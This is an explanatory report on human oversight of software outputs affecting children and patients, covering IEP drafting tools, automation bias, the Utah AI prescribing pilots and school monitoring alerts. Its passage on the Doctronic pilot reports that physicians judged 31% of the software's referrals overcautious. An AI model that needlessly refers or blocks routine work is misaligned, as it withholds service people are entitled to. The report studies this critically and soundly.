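# Human review of automated decisions about vulnerable users in clinical and educational software

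## What human review is and whom it protects

Human review means that a person checks what software has produced and can change or reject it. Clinics and schools rely on it because they now use software to draft therapy goals and education plans, write messages, raise alerts about people at risk and recommend what care to give or refuse. This report calls what the software produces the output, and the clinician, teacher or caseworker who checks it the reviewer. The people affected are often children, patients or people with disabilities, and many of them could not spot a mistake themselves.

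### A goal for one child

In the United States, a pupil with a disability has an individualized education program (IEP), a legally binding document that sets goals for the year and the services the school will provide. Mary Acebu, who teaches special education at a middle school in Bay Point, California, used to spend about 45 minutes writing three or four goals for one pupil. According to NPR's *Overworked and understaffed* (2026), she now loads state standards and assessments into a chatbot, has it draft the goals, and double-checks everything. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, found that 57% of special education teachers used AI to help develop such plans in the 2024-25 school year, up from 39% the year before. K-12 Dive reported that the center polled 275 of these teachers and that 15% said they had used AI to write a plan in full. The figure does not show how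 many of them then read the plan closely.

A drafted goal can meet the criteria for a good goal and still be wrong for the child. Here is an invented example: "By next May, given a fifth-grade passage, the student will answer comprehension questions with 80% accuracy in four out of five weekly tests." This has everything that *Informing Intervention*, a study of goals for autistic pupils, lists for a high-quality goal: an observable behaviour, the conditions for it, a target with a deadline and a way of measuring progress. But a pupil who already scores 78% has almost nothing to learn from it, and a pupil who scores 15% may have no chance of reaching it. The 80% target may not reflect a judgement about the child, since most plans from the two commercial generators tested for Foo Law Lab's *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students* (2025) used the same figure.

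So the teacher needs evidence to compare the draft with, such as reading records, recent test results and her own observations. If she sees only the draft, she can check little beyond its grammar and format. Good wording makes this easy to forget. In Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs* (2026), Casey Celeste, another special education teacher, gets drafts from ChatGPT that usually sound "professional and perfectly worded", but the knowledge of the child in them comes from her.

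She also needs the power to change the goal. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn of "pseudo-options", where a person only seems able to influence the result. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog, describes a real case. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

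Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight, two of which are evidence and power. The other two are that reviewers have enough self-control to keep their attention on the task and act on their decisions, and that they want to reduce the risk. A teacher with thirty plans due on Friday may have the evidence and authority she needs and still not pay enough attention.

Review is also meant to protect the child, who will live with the goal for a year. Toolmakers tend to describe this safeguard as one professional's approval. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), for instance, states that a special-education teacher must review, revise and sign off any final plan. US federal regulations involve more people, requiring a team that includes the child's parents to develop the plan in a meeting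 (eCFR, *Individualized Education Programs*). Acebu's double-check is therefore an early step, and the meeting gives others a chance to find what she missed.

### When the reviewer looks

Acebu's check is an example of prior approval, meaning review that a person must finish before the output takes effect. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) give a clinical example in *AI and Human Oversight*. Software screens candidates for a drug trial, and a researcher confirms its selections after considering each patient's health, medical history and other medicines. They call this arrangement "human-in-the-loop", a phrase that many policies use loosely for any kind of review. The EDPS regards the period before an output takes effect as the most consequential for oversight, because the reviewer can still prevent the harm. Prior approval also causes delay, which can itself do harm in an emergency, and requires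 someone to spend time on every output.

Letting software handle most cases and pass only flagged ones to a person is cheaper than having a person review every case. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and hands over those it cannot deal with, such as a report that may be serious after all. In a school, a counsellor might read only the pupil messages that a monitoring tool has marked as possible signs of self-harm. The weak point is the flagging, and the EDPS warns against assuming that a system will pass unusual cases to a person, since it may have no mechanism for doing so or may fail to detect that a case is unusual. If the school's tool misses a pupil's message, the counsellor does not review it.

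In a sample audit, someone examines a selection of outputs that have already taken effect. A clinic's pharmacist might read fifty of last month's automated medication reminders, or a special education coordinator might check one in twenty of the progress summaries that software sent to parents last term. Such an audit is good at finding a repeated fault, such as the same 80% target in every plan. It comes too late to prevent harm from those outputs, and it can easily miss a rare but serious error.

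Review on appeal starts when someone affected by a decision asks for it. For example, a patient might ask a doctor to reconsider software's refusal of home care, or parents might ask a teacher to look again at the reading group that software recommended for their son. This kind of review costs the organisation least, because most people never appeal. But it only works for people who have noticed that something is wrong, know they can challenge the decision and feel able to do so.

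### What makes a user vulnerable

In this report, a vulnerable user is a person affected by the software's output who is less able to notice an error, object to it or go elsewhere. Common reasons are age, disability, illness and dependence on the service. Vulnerability can be temporary, as when a hospital consultant has a high fever.

The first difficulty is often noticing a mistake. A thirteen-year-old who is still learning to read cannot proofread her own education plan. Her parents may do little better. Stone (2026) observes in *Parents Are Bringing AI to the IEP Meeting. How Should Teachers Respond?* that the process produces a stack of papers full of terms parents may not understand. The EDPS points out that people may not even know software took part in the decision, which adds to the imbalance of power between them and the organisation. Those who do notice a mistake may still find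 it hard to object. Many of Celeste's pupils do not speak, and a patient who can speak may keep quiet to avoid annoying the only therapist with a free appointment. A dissatisfied family may also be unable to go elsewhere, because only one school district and one clinic are within reach.

Most software users catch some errors themselves, without anyone planning it. For example, a man who asks a chatbot for a travel plan sees that the hotel is in the wrong city and asks again. Suppose that software produces 100 defective outputs and reviewers correct 70 of them. If users notice and correct half of the remaining 30, then 15 defects cause harm. If users can't notice any, all 30 do, so the harm doubles even though the software and the reviewers are the same.

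The organisation also loses the complaints that would reveal bad decisions. A clinic soon learns that its advice is bad when patients argue with it, but a school whose pupils cannot argue gets no complaints whether their goals are good or bad.

Other people can restore part of the missing check. US rules require schools to give parents the chance to take part in the IEP meeting, to provide an interpreter where necessary and to give them a free copy of the plan. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite work on melanoma detection suggesting that patients who reason alongside their physician can prompt the physician to engage more critically with the software, though they add that patients' contribution is more psychological than factual. Some users have less of this help than others. If a school cannot persuade the parents to attend, it may hold the meeting without them, and the child then depends entirely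 on the professionals in the room.

### How reviewers go wrong

Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the classic definition by Mosier and colleagues, "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

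Two kinds of error result. A commission error is following a wrong output. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, Van Zyl (2026) stresses that clinicians can make this error even when they have information that contradicts the advice. For example, a psychologist might accept a suggested diagnosis of depression even though her own notes describe a week of sleepless elation. An omission error is failing to act because the software gave no prompt, as when a caseworker does not call a family because no alert appeared.

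*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) found both omission and commission errors in one experiment. In it, 120 senior medical students prescribed from lists that each contained one drug the patient should not have. Without software, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of cases. When they had alerting software that failed to flag the drug, they missed it in 78%. The omission error is the increase from 49% to 78%, since the students missed the rest without any automation to bias them. When the software raised false alarms about safe drugs, the students withheld the safe drug in 64% of cases, against 7% without software, which is the commission error. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

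Drafts invite omission errors less obviously than alerts do. Suppose a drafted plan contains a reading goal and a maths goal, both sound, but nothing about the outbursts the teacher has been recording since autumn. She improves the wording of the two goals and approves a plan that is correct in what it says but lacks the goal the child most needs.

### Two standards of success

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) name two standards for judging a review. The person and the software together should do better than the software alone, and no worse than the person alone. A review can meet either standard and fail the other.

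The table gives the share of correct answers in three experimental tasks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives the hotel and bird figures as examples. The heart-sound figures come from Schlicker and colleagues, who asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify recordings as normal or abnormal while the software's advice got steadily worse. The heart-sound row shows the last stage, when all the advice was wrong.

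| Task | Software alone | Person alone | Together | Better than the software alone? | No worse than the person alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | No | Yes |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Classifying heart sounds | 0% | above 58% | 58% | Yes | No |

People judging the hotel reviews did better with the software's help than alone, but the software would have done better without them. Doctors judging the heart sounds easily outperformed the software, but this shows little because the software was always wrong, and they would have done better without seeing its advice.

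The more accurate the software, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. Let *a* be the share of outputs that are right, *c* the catch rate (here, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects), and *d* the spoiling rate (the share of right outputs that the reviewer makes wrong). The share of correct results after review is then *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*c*, and review beats the software alone only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ad*. The catch rate must therefore be more than one and a half times the spoiling rate if the software is right 60% of the time, and more than nine times if it is right 90% of the time. Schlicker and colleagues' participants fell short of this in the opening stage, when the software was right 90% of the time and they, with its help, were right 81% of the time. Uncaught software errors can account for at most 10 of the roughly 19 wrong answers in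 every hundred, so the participants must have turned at least eight correct recommendations into mistakes.

The standard "no worse than the person alone" protects the patient or pupil from losing out when the software arrives. "Better than the software alone" tests whether the reviewer adds accuracy, and it is harder to meet. Across the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with software did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person alone and the software alone. That average may understate what people can achieve with software, according to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same studies, because most of them gave people little chance to learn from feedback. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why a person should be involved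 at all, legal and ethical reasons aside, if always following the software would give better results. In clinics and schools, those legal and ethical reasons usually apply. A clinic may well keep a reviewer who adds no accuracy, because someone has to answer for the decision, but it should then not count the review as protection against error.

Both standards compare averages, so a review can meet them even if it leaves vulnerable users worse off. Among 100 pupils, ten of whom do not speak, teachers working alone might write suitable goals for 80, including eight of the ten. Software alone might write suitable goals for 75, and teachers and software together for 85. The review would then meet both standards, even if only four of the ten pupils who do not speak had a suitable goal. The school would find this out only if it counted those ten separately.

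## Deciding which outputs a person must review

In many clinics and schools, software produces more outputs than staff can read closely. Someone has to decide which outputs need approval before they take effect, which can be checked afterward, and which tasks the software should not do. It makes sense to decide this separately for each kind of output, because one program may both send appointment reminders and suggest medication changes, and a clinic has no reason to review the two in the same way.

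### Five questions about an output

Whether a person must review an output depends first on how much harm an error could do. The American Medical Informatics Association argues in *Proposed Policy Positions* that greater potential harm calls for more human oversight. Kandikatla and Radeljić likewise want a person actively involved where the risk is medium or high, and accept looser supervision where it is low. Estimates of harm should account for the people an error would hurt most. A reminder with the wrong date is a nuisance to most patients, but someone who cannot use the phone may miss a monthly injection they depend on.

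The next factor is whether the harm can be undone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which supervises trials of AI in regulated work, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the greater the harm from a wrong answer and the harder it is to undo, the less willing the office is to allow a test. Correcting the output may not undo the harm. If a school rewrites a poor reading goal in March, the pupil has still lost the months since September.

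The organisation should then ask who else would notice an error in time. It should count only people who will see the output and know enough to judge it. A pharmacist may spot a dangerous dose, but one who sees only the prescription cannot tell that software misread the patient's photograph.

The number of outputs determines how much time review takes. At six minutes each, 400 outputs a week take 40 hours, which is a full-time job. If a clinic can spare only ten hours, its reviewers will have 90 seconds for each output. This calculation should come after the questions about harm, because a dangerous output is just as dangerous when there are thousands of others, but managers often start with it. A clinic that cannot review dangerous outputs properly should have the software produce fewer of them.

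Finally, the reviewer needs evidence to judge the output. AMIA regards a clinician's check as insufficient by itself, partly because a clinician has limited information in any one interaction. If a teacher has no reading records for a new pupil, her approval of a drafted reading goal does little to check whether it is suitable. The school should get the records before setting the goal.

The table applies these questions to four invented cases, assuming that the evidence is available and the numbers are manageable.

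| Output | Harm if wrong | Can it be undone? | Who else might notice? | Reasonable review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of a routine check-up | A missed appointment | Yes, by rebooking | Most patients | Sample audit |
| Progress summary for parents | Needless worry or false comfort | Usually, by a correction | Some parents | Sample audit, with prior approval if it reports a sharp decline |
| Yearly goal for a pupil who does not speak | A year of unsuitable teaching | Only in part | Parents, if they attend the meeting | Prior approval |
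| New dose of a heart medicine | Serious illness or death | Perhaps not | A pharmacist, for some errors | Prior approval |

### Reading everything, reading what is flagged, or sampling

Requiring a person to approve every output before it is used suits software that produces few outputs, each of them dangerous. It also suits new software, because nobody yet knows where the errors are. It leaves a record of every case in which the reviewer disagreed with the software, which the organisation will need if it later wants to review less. However, as the number of outputs grows, reviewers give each one less attention.

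A review threshold lets staff spend more time on fewer outputs. Suppose software drafts 1,000 messages to parents, 50 of them defective, and a school has 1,000 minutes for review. If staff spend one minute on each message and catch 40% of the defects, they catch 20. Alternatively, the software could flag the 200 drafts with the lowest confidence scores, and staff could spend five minutes on each and catch 80% of the defects in them. If the flagged drafts contain 35 defects, staff catch 28. If the flags are no better than chance, the flagged drafts contain ten defects and staff catch eight. With these figures, flagging catches more defects than reading every message only if the flagged drafts contain more than half of the defects.

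Software can report high confidence in a wrong output, so a threshold based on its uncertainty will miss some errors. A school can also require a person to read every draft that mentions medication, an injury or a change of placement, whatever the reported confidence. This works only if the software identifies such content correctly, but staff can test that in advance with sample messages.

Auditing a sample of outputs takes the least work, and it is enough where errors are mild and easy to correct. It is also useful alongside a threshold, because staff can find out what the flags miss only by reading some unflagged outputs.

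### The Utah acne pilot

An organisation can also start with prior approval and reduce it as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with acne prescriptions. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its software to issue initial prescriptions, which the company called a first in the United States. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), an adult verifies their identity, gives consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles with a phone. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that some patients were already receiving prescriptions this way that month.

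Physicians' involvement decreases in three stages:

- **First 100 patients.** Two licensed physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
- **Up to 500 patients.** The software issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
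- **After that.** A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involved a side effect or that the software passed to a person.

Before the next stage, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the company to show 95% agreement between the software and the physicians, no serious adverse events and no missed "hard stops", and to get written approval from the state. A hard stop is a rule that blocks a prescription or sends the case to a person. These rules cover patients under 18, severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding and known reasons to avoid a medicine. The software may prescribe only treatments for the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and not tablets.

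If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it to the state within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription in advance. Patients can consult a physician free of charge at any time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm that the software's outputs cause. It also specifies that the state does not endorse the product.

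The answers to the five questions are favorable for this use. A skin cream seldom does serious harm, and a patient who reacts badly can stop using it. The patients are adults who can see how the cream affects their faces. A few hundred cases are manageable, and the questionnaire and scans give a physician evidence to judge. A clinic that used the same three stages for children's therapy goals would have few of these advantages. A child may not notice that a goal is wrong, and can't get back a year spent on it.

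### What evidence would justify less review

A first stage of 100 patients is large enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. If 3% of patients suffered a serious reaction, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 100. Agreement in 95 of 100 cases is compatible with a long-run agreement rate of about 89%. Good results in the first stage can justify continuing with close supervision, but they cannot prove that the software is safe.

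The safety record of the first stage is also weak evidence of how safe the software is by itself, because two physicians stop its bad prescriptions. The prescriptions they reject are better evidence, and someone should work out what would have happened if each had reached the patient. Five disagreements about which of two mild creams to use would be a good result, but a single rejected prescription for a pregnant patient should keep the software from moving to the next stage.

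Physicians' agreement with the software is convincing only if they reach their own view. A physician who sees the software's choice first may accept it because of automation bias. The state can check for this by comparing how often the two reviewers agree with each other and with the software. Two dermatologists who often disagree with each other but almost never with the software may be following it. In an earlier Utah pilot on repeat prescriptions, clinicians agreed with the software as often as with one another, according to slides from the State of Utah.

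That earlier pilot, run by the company Doctronic, also shows that the agreement rate depends on how agreement is defined. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of its first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to physicians, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious. If overcaution counts as disagreement, overall agreement was about 85%. But overcaution mainly takes up time. The riskier disagreements, between six and seven of every 100 cases, were those in which the software would have renewed a medicine and the physician wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result.

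The mix of reviewed cases matters as well as the number. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the Doctronic pilot covers 192 drugs. Under the original agreement, the software could start renewing prescriptions without prior human approval after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of 1.3 per drug. A good result could have come almost entirely from a few common blood pressure tablets. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before prior approval can end for that group. A school could likewise require separate evidence for reading goals and behaviour goals.

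Who judges the results also matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the Doctronic figures come from the company's own physicians. The state has since arranged an outside evaluation. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot in April 2026. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter recommending this, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They argued that renewing a prescription involves reassessing the patient, including checking for side effects and new drug interactions. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation.

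Moving from later review of every case to a 10% sample requires different evidence. By then the software has been prescribing without prior approval, so its record of harm is informative. Even if none of 500 patients has a serious event, however, the true rate could still be six in 1,000. In this last stage, the physician will not see most cases, so safety also depends on patients reporting side effects. Before the state allows sampling, someone should contact patients who have not complained and ask how they are.

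Evidence also goes out of date when the software changes. TechTarget quotes the health law scholar Michelle Mello on "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption without the same scrutiny. A new version should therefore go back to an earlier stage, at least until staff have compared its outputs with the old version's. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page showed Utah's pilot still under full prior approval, with no serious incidents reported and no robust evidence of benefit.

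### Alerts and rare events

Unlike software that drafts text, alerting software determines which cases a person will look at. Its performance is measured by sensitivity, the share of people at risk whom it flags, and specificity, the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag, but both can be high even when most alerts are false.

Suppose a tool scans the accounts of 10,000 pupils for signs of self-harm, and 20 of them are at risk. With a sensitivity of 80%, the tool flags 16 of the 20. With a specificity of 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 9,980, which is about 100 pupils. A counsellor receives about 116 alerts, and about one in seven is correct. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 19 hours. Her review cannot catch the four at-risk pupils the tool missed, because she sees only the flagged accounts.

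The school can change the threshold at which the tool raises an alert. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more pupils. The sensitivity and specificity in the table are invented, but real tools have the same trade-off.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts | At-risk pupils flagged | At-risk pupils missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 99.8% | 32 | 12 | 8 | 5 hours |
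| Middle | 80% | 99% | 116 | 16 | 4 | 19 hours |
| Loose | 95% | 95% | 518 | 19 | 1 | 86 hours |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one finds four more pupils for 14 more hours of work, or three and a half hours per extra pupil. Moving from middle to loose finds three more for 67 hours, or about 22 hours per extra pupil. A school may well think that finding a child in danger is worth 22 hours, but if the counsellor still has only 19 hours in total, she can spend just over two minutes on each alert and may dismiss some of the true ones. If she wrongly dismissed four of the 19, the school would help 15 pupils, one fewer than if it had kept the middle setting and she had recognised all 16. The loose setting also means that an adult reads the private writing of 499 pupils who were not at risk.

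A sample audit would do little to find the missed pupils. At the middle setting, four of the 9,884 unflagged pupils are at risk, so a random sample of 500 would probably include none of them. The school needs other ways to find these pupils, such as reports from worried teachers and a counsellor whom pupils can approach.

A smaller share of dropout warnings would be false at the same accuracy, because dropping out is more common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 pupils were going to leave school early, a tool with the same 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 800 of them and 90 others, so about nine in ten warnings would be right. Real dropout tools may be much less accurate, because they predict events years away. But a school has weeks to check a warning against attendance, marks and what the teachers know.

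How much review a dropout warning needs depends on what the school does with it. Offering a tutor does little harm to a pupil who would have finished anyway, so the software can send the offer without prior approval. Moving a pupil to an easier course because of the same warning could lower teachers' expectations for years, so a person who knows the pupil should approve the move first. That person should also look for the reason behind the warning, which may be something the school can fix, such as an unreliable bus.

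### False alarms in schools

Outsiders can seldom calculate how often monitoring tools are wrong, because the companies keep their false-alarm rates to themselves and the figures become public only if schools track them (Fortune, 2025). The Associated Press examined alerts that Gaggle, a company that scans pupils' accounts, sent to schools in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds of the more than 1,200 alerts sent in ten months to be nonissues, including over 200 false alarms from homework. In another case, the school called photography students to the principal's office because Gaggle had supposedly detected nudity.

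A third of the Lawrence alerts were therefore worth someone's attention. That is higher than the one in seven in the invented example, but the rates are not directly comparable because Gaggle looks for drug use, bullying and threats as well as self-harm. The alerts also don't show how many pupils the software missed, since a pupil who triggers no alert leaves no record. The homework figure suggests that excluding assignments from the scan would be an easy improvement. But some pupils reveal their troubles in essays, and the school would then depend on teachers to notice them when marking.

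Some monitoring companies have their own staff screen alerts before schools receive them. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Ten reported using AI to flag pupils' activity, and only six reported having a human review team. A school that buys such a service should ask whether anyone screens the alerts, and what that person knows about the pupils.

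According to BuzzFeed News' *Revealed*, Gaggle wrote in 2017 that its moderators individually reviewed over a million blocked student communications a month. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 50 people working full time. Remotive's *[Hiring] Content Moderator @Gaggle Net* advertises temporary, non-renewing contracts for people who want to set their own schedule. *Meet the gatekeepers of students' private lives* (Keierleber, 2022) describes a moderator in Pittsburgh who did the job on a laptop in the stands while her child played basketball. She hid the screen from the other parents because the material included sexual images of children.

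A screener who doesn't know the pupils can remove obvious false alarms, such as an alert about an essay on a violent novel, but cannot tell whether a bleak joke is normal for a particular boy, as his counsellor might. Alerts can also arrive while the counsellor is asleep, because 12 of the 14 companies O'Daffer and Bloss studied monitor pupils around the clock. Two offered crisis response by their own staff, who could contact the police at their discretion. A school should decide in advance who receives alerts at night and what that person may do before someone who knows the pupil has seen the alert.

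More alerts also mean more copies of sensitive writing. While investigating school monitoring, The Seattle Times and the Associated Press accidentally got access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents through a records request. Newsday reported that the documents were stored without a password, so anyone with the link could read them.

### What happens after an alert

The harm of a false alarm depends on the response to it. If a counsellor talks to a pupil for five minutes and finds nothing wrong, the pupil may be embarrassed. WUSF (2025) reports that, after a Gaggle alert, a court confined a girl to her home for eight weeks, ordered a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the system properly and that he wished the incident had been "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement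 moment."

Futurism reports that Tennessee and Florida require schools to tell the police when students hint at violence in any form. It also reports that in Polk County, Florida, where Gaggle flagged about 500 students over four years, at least 72 were arrested or hospitalised against their will. The figures do not show how many of these interventions were justified, but an alert can quickly have consequences that nobody can undo. A person therefore needs to review each alert before the police become involved, wherever the law allows.

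Even a quick and correct review can fail if others do not act on it. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes how a camera system mistook a bag of crisps for a weapon while four teenagers waited for a lift outside their Baltimore high school. *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* (Bureau of AI) reports that school officials looked at the footage, recognised the bag and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but the police still came. The students allege in a lawsuit that at least six patrol cars arrived, that some officers had their guns drawn, and that officers handcuffed and searched them. The state's education inspector later found that the school had failed in how it delegated authority and that the principal had apparently never received training on the tool. A school can test for this problem with a drill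 in which someone cancels a false alert and the others check whether the response stops.

### Alerts in hospitals

An alert that a hospital patient may be getting worse should go straight to a nurse, who checks it at the bedside. Alerts about suicide risk need more caution. A clinician can talk to the patient immediately, but should make her own assessment before anyone restricts the patient's freedom. Few patients attempt suicide in any given month, so most of these alerts are likely to be false, by the same arithmetic as for the 10,000 pupils.

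Choosing a threshold also involves judging which errors are worse. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* (Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues, 2025) discusses software from Singapore that estimates whether an emergency patient will die within 30 days. Nurses there already sort patients into four categories of urgency. Under the proposed system, a score of 26 or more out of 59 would suggest moving the patient up one category, and a lower score would suggest moving them down one. The nurse would make the final decision. One study found that this threshold gave the best combination of sensitivity and specificity, but the two kinds of error are not equally harmful. A patient wrongly moved up takes someone else's place in the queue, while one wrongly moved down may deteriorate in the waiting room. A hospital could reasonably require stronger evidence, or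 a second nurse's opinion, before anyone moves a patient down.

In tests on the past records of 42,676 patients, the score predicted deaths better than the existing categories did. That does not show that it improves care, so the developers proposed a six-month "silent trial", in which the software would calculate scores for new patients but nurses would not see them. The trial would hide the scores because nurses who act on them change what happens to patients. If the software flags a patient and staff treat them at once, the patient may survive, and the alert then looks like a false alarm. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues also warn of the opposite problem, in which a wrong prediction affects the patient's care in a way that makes the prediction come true, so it counts as a success.

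A school could not run the same trial with self-harm alerts, because it would have to ignore new messages from pupils in danger. It could instead run the tool on old messages from pupils whose later history counsellors know, if it has permission to use them. Staff could then count the false alarms and the missed pupils before choosing a threshold.

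## Checking a software-written goal or treatment plan

Yearly goals and treatment plans need prior approval, and it helps to check them in a fixed order:

1. Compare every stated fact with the record.
2. Confirm the starting level with recent evidence.
3. Look for needs that the draft leaves out.
4. Ask whether the target and methods fit this person.
5. Ask whether the text would change if only the person's sex, race or religion changed.
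6. Check that someone can measure progress.
7. Take the draft to the family and, where possible, to the pupil or patient.

The reviewer checks the facts first because a target cannot fit a pupil if the draft is wrong about what he can do now. This takes time, but drafting with software saves some. Edutopia reports that Celeste used to need four to six hours to write a solid plan and that AI has cut this by more than half. Even if she spent an hour checking the draft, she would finish sooner than before.

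### What quality ratings measure

Most research on software-written goals assesses whether they are well written. Several studies use the same scale, the Revised IEP/IFSP Goals and Objectives Rating Instrument (R-GORI). (An IFSP is the equivalent US plan for a child under three.) A rater answers ten yes-or-no questions about a goal, and each yes earns one point.

| Quality | Points | What the rater looks for |
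|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 2 | The skill matters in daily life, and someone else would have to do the task if the pupil could not |
| Generality | 3 | The pupil can use the skill in different places, with different people and materials |
| Instructional context | 2 | Teachers and carers can teach the skill in ordinary settings, and the wording is free of jargon |
| Measurability | 3 | An observer can see or count the behaviour, in stated conditions and against a stated criterion |

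Teachers with a chatbot have tended to score higher on this scale than teachers without one. For *Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism* (2024), Rakap and Balikci randomly divided 30 special education teachers into two groups of 15. Both groups received written advice on setting specific, measurable goals, and one also received a handout on using ChatGPT. According to Government Technology, the teachers with ChatGPT scored between 9.1 and 10, and those without it scored between 5.5 and 9.2. In another trial, Rakap found that novice teachers wrote better goals in less time with ChatGPT, whether or not they had previous training.

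Forty-four trainee teachers wrote better goals, and wrote them faster, after a training phase and with access to ChatGPT. These goals were compared with the trainees' own earlier ones, so practice and training may explain part of the improvement. Nobody recorded how much of ChatGPT's text the trainees changed, so it is hard to judge how well they reviewed it.

Experienced teachers seem to gain less. Danielle Waterfield of the University of Virginia and her colleagues asked 56 special educators in 22 states to write goals from a pupil's profile, both on their own and with ChatGPT. Edutopia reports that the team found no statistically significant difference between the two sets on six qualities, including clarity and measurability. A study of this size can miss a small difference, so the sets may not have been equally good. A literature review in NASET's *Special Educator e-Journal* (2026),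 published for US special education teachers, concludes that the tools help most where teachers have the least practice in writing goals, which fits the results so far.

A small Greek study, *Enhancing IEP Design in Inclusive Primary Settings Through ChatGPT* (2025), shows how a score can mislead. Three teachers who used ChatGPT had an average total of 52.7, against 16.8 for three who did not. But a single goal can earn at most ten points, and the ChatGPT users wrote 271 goals while the others wrote 97, so the totals probably reflect the number of goals as well as their quality. With only six teachers, the difference in averages was not statistically significant. Drafting more goals also gives teachers more to check, about 90 goals each for the ChatGPT users in this study.

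A goal can also earn all ten points and still be useless to the child. Take an invented goal for Maya, a four-year-old: "At meals and snacks, at home and at school, when someone offers her two foods, Maya will name the one she wants in four out of five chances." Choosing food matters in daily life, and if Maya cannot do it, someone has to choose for her. She can use the skill in several places, with several people and many foods. Any parent or teacher could teach it over a meal, the wording is plain, and an observer could count the successes. A rater who sees only the text would therefore give it ten points, whatever Maya can already do. But if she already names forty foods, she has nothing to learn from this goal, and if she does not speak and asks for things by pointing at pictures, it requires the wrong skill.

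Impersonal goals, which would suit almost any pupil, may even score higher for generality, because raters also consider whether a skill is relevant across types of disability.

People also write goals with the same weakness. *Exploring the role of ChatGPT in special education* cites an analysis of 206 plans from 60 Turkish schools, which found that the contents often did not match the pupils' documented needs. A rater could have found some of those goals clear and measurable, and would have seen the mismatch only by comparing the plan with the pupil's record.

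### Facts and starting level

In 2025, Foo Law Lab, a technology testing group at Georgetown University, showed that software-written plans can contain factual errors. Its testers used public demonstrations of two plan generators, MagicSchool and Playground IEP. A teacher types a description of a pupil, and the software produces a full plan almost immediately.

Both generators added details that nobody had given them. When the testers described autistic pupils, MagicSchool added problems with social communication, sensory input and moving between activities to the plans. When a prompt left out important information, Playground filled in a fifth-grade pupil and a goal about self-regulation. Playground's tool for behaviour plans, which set out how staff should prevent and respond to difficult behaviour, gave an unnamed 16-year-old the name Jordan and described another plan as being for "a hypothetical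 11-year-old Asian student".

An assumed sensory problem is more dangerous than a wrong name, which is easy to notice. Many autistic pupils do have sensory problems, so an experienced reviewer may miss the mistake. If it stays in the plan, a boy who likes noise may spend his lessons in a quiet room.

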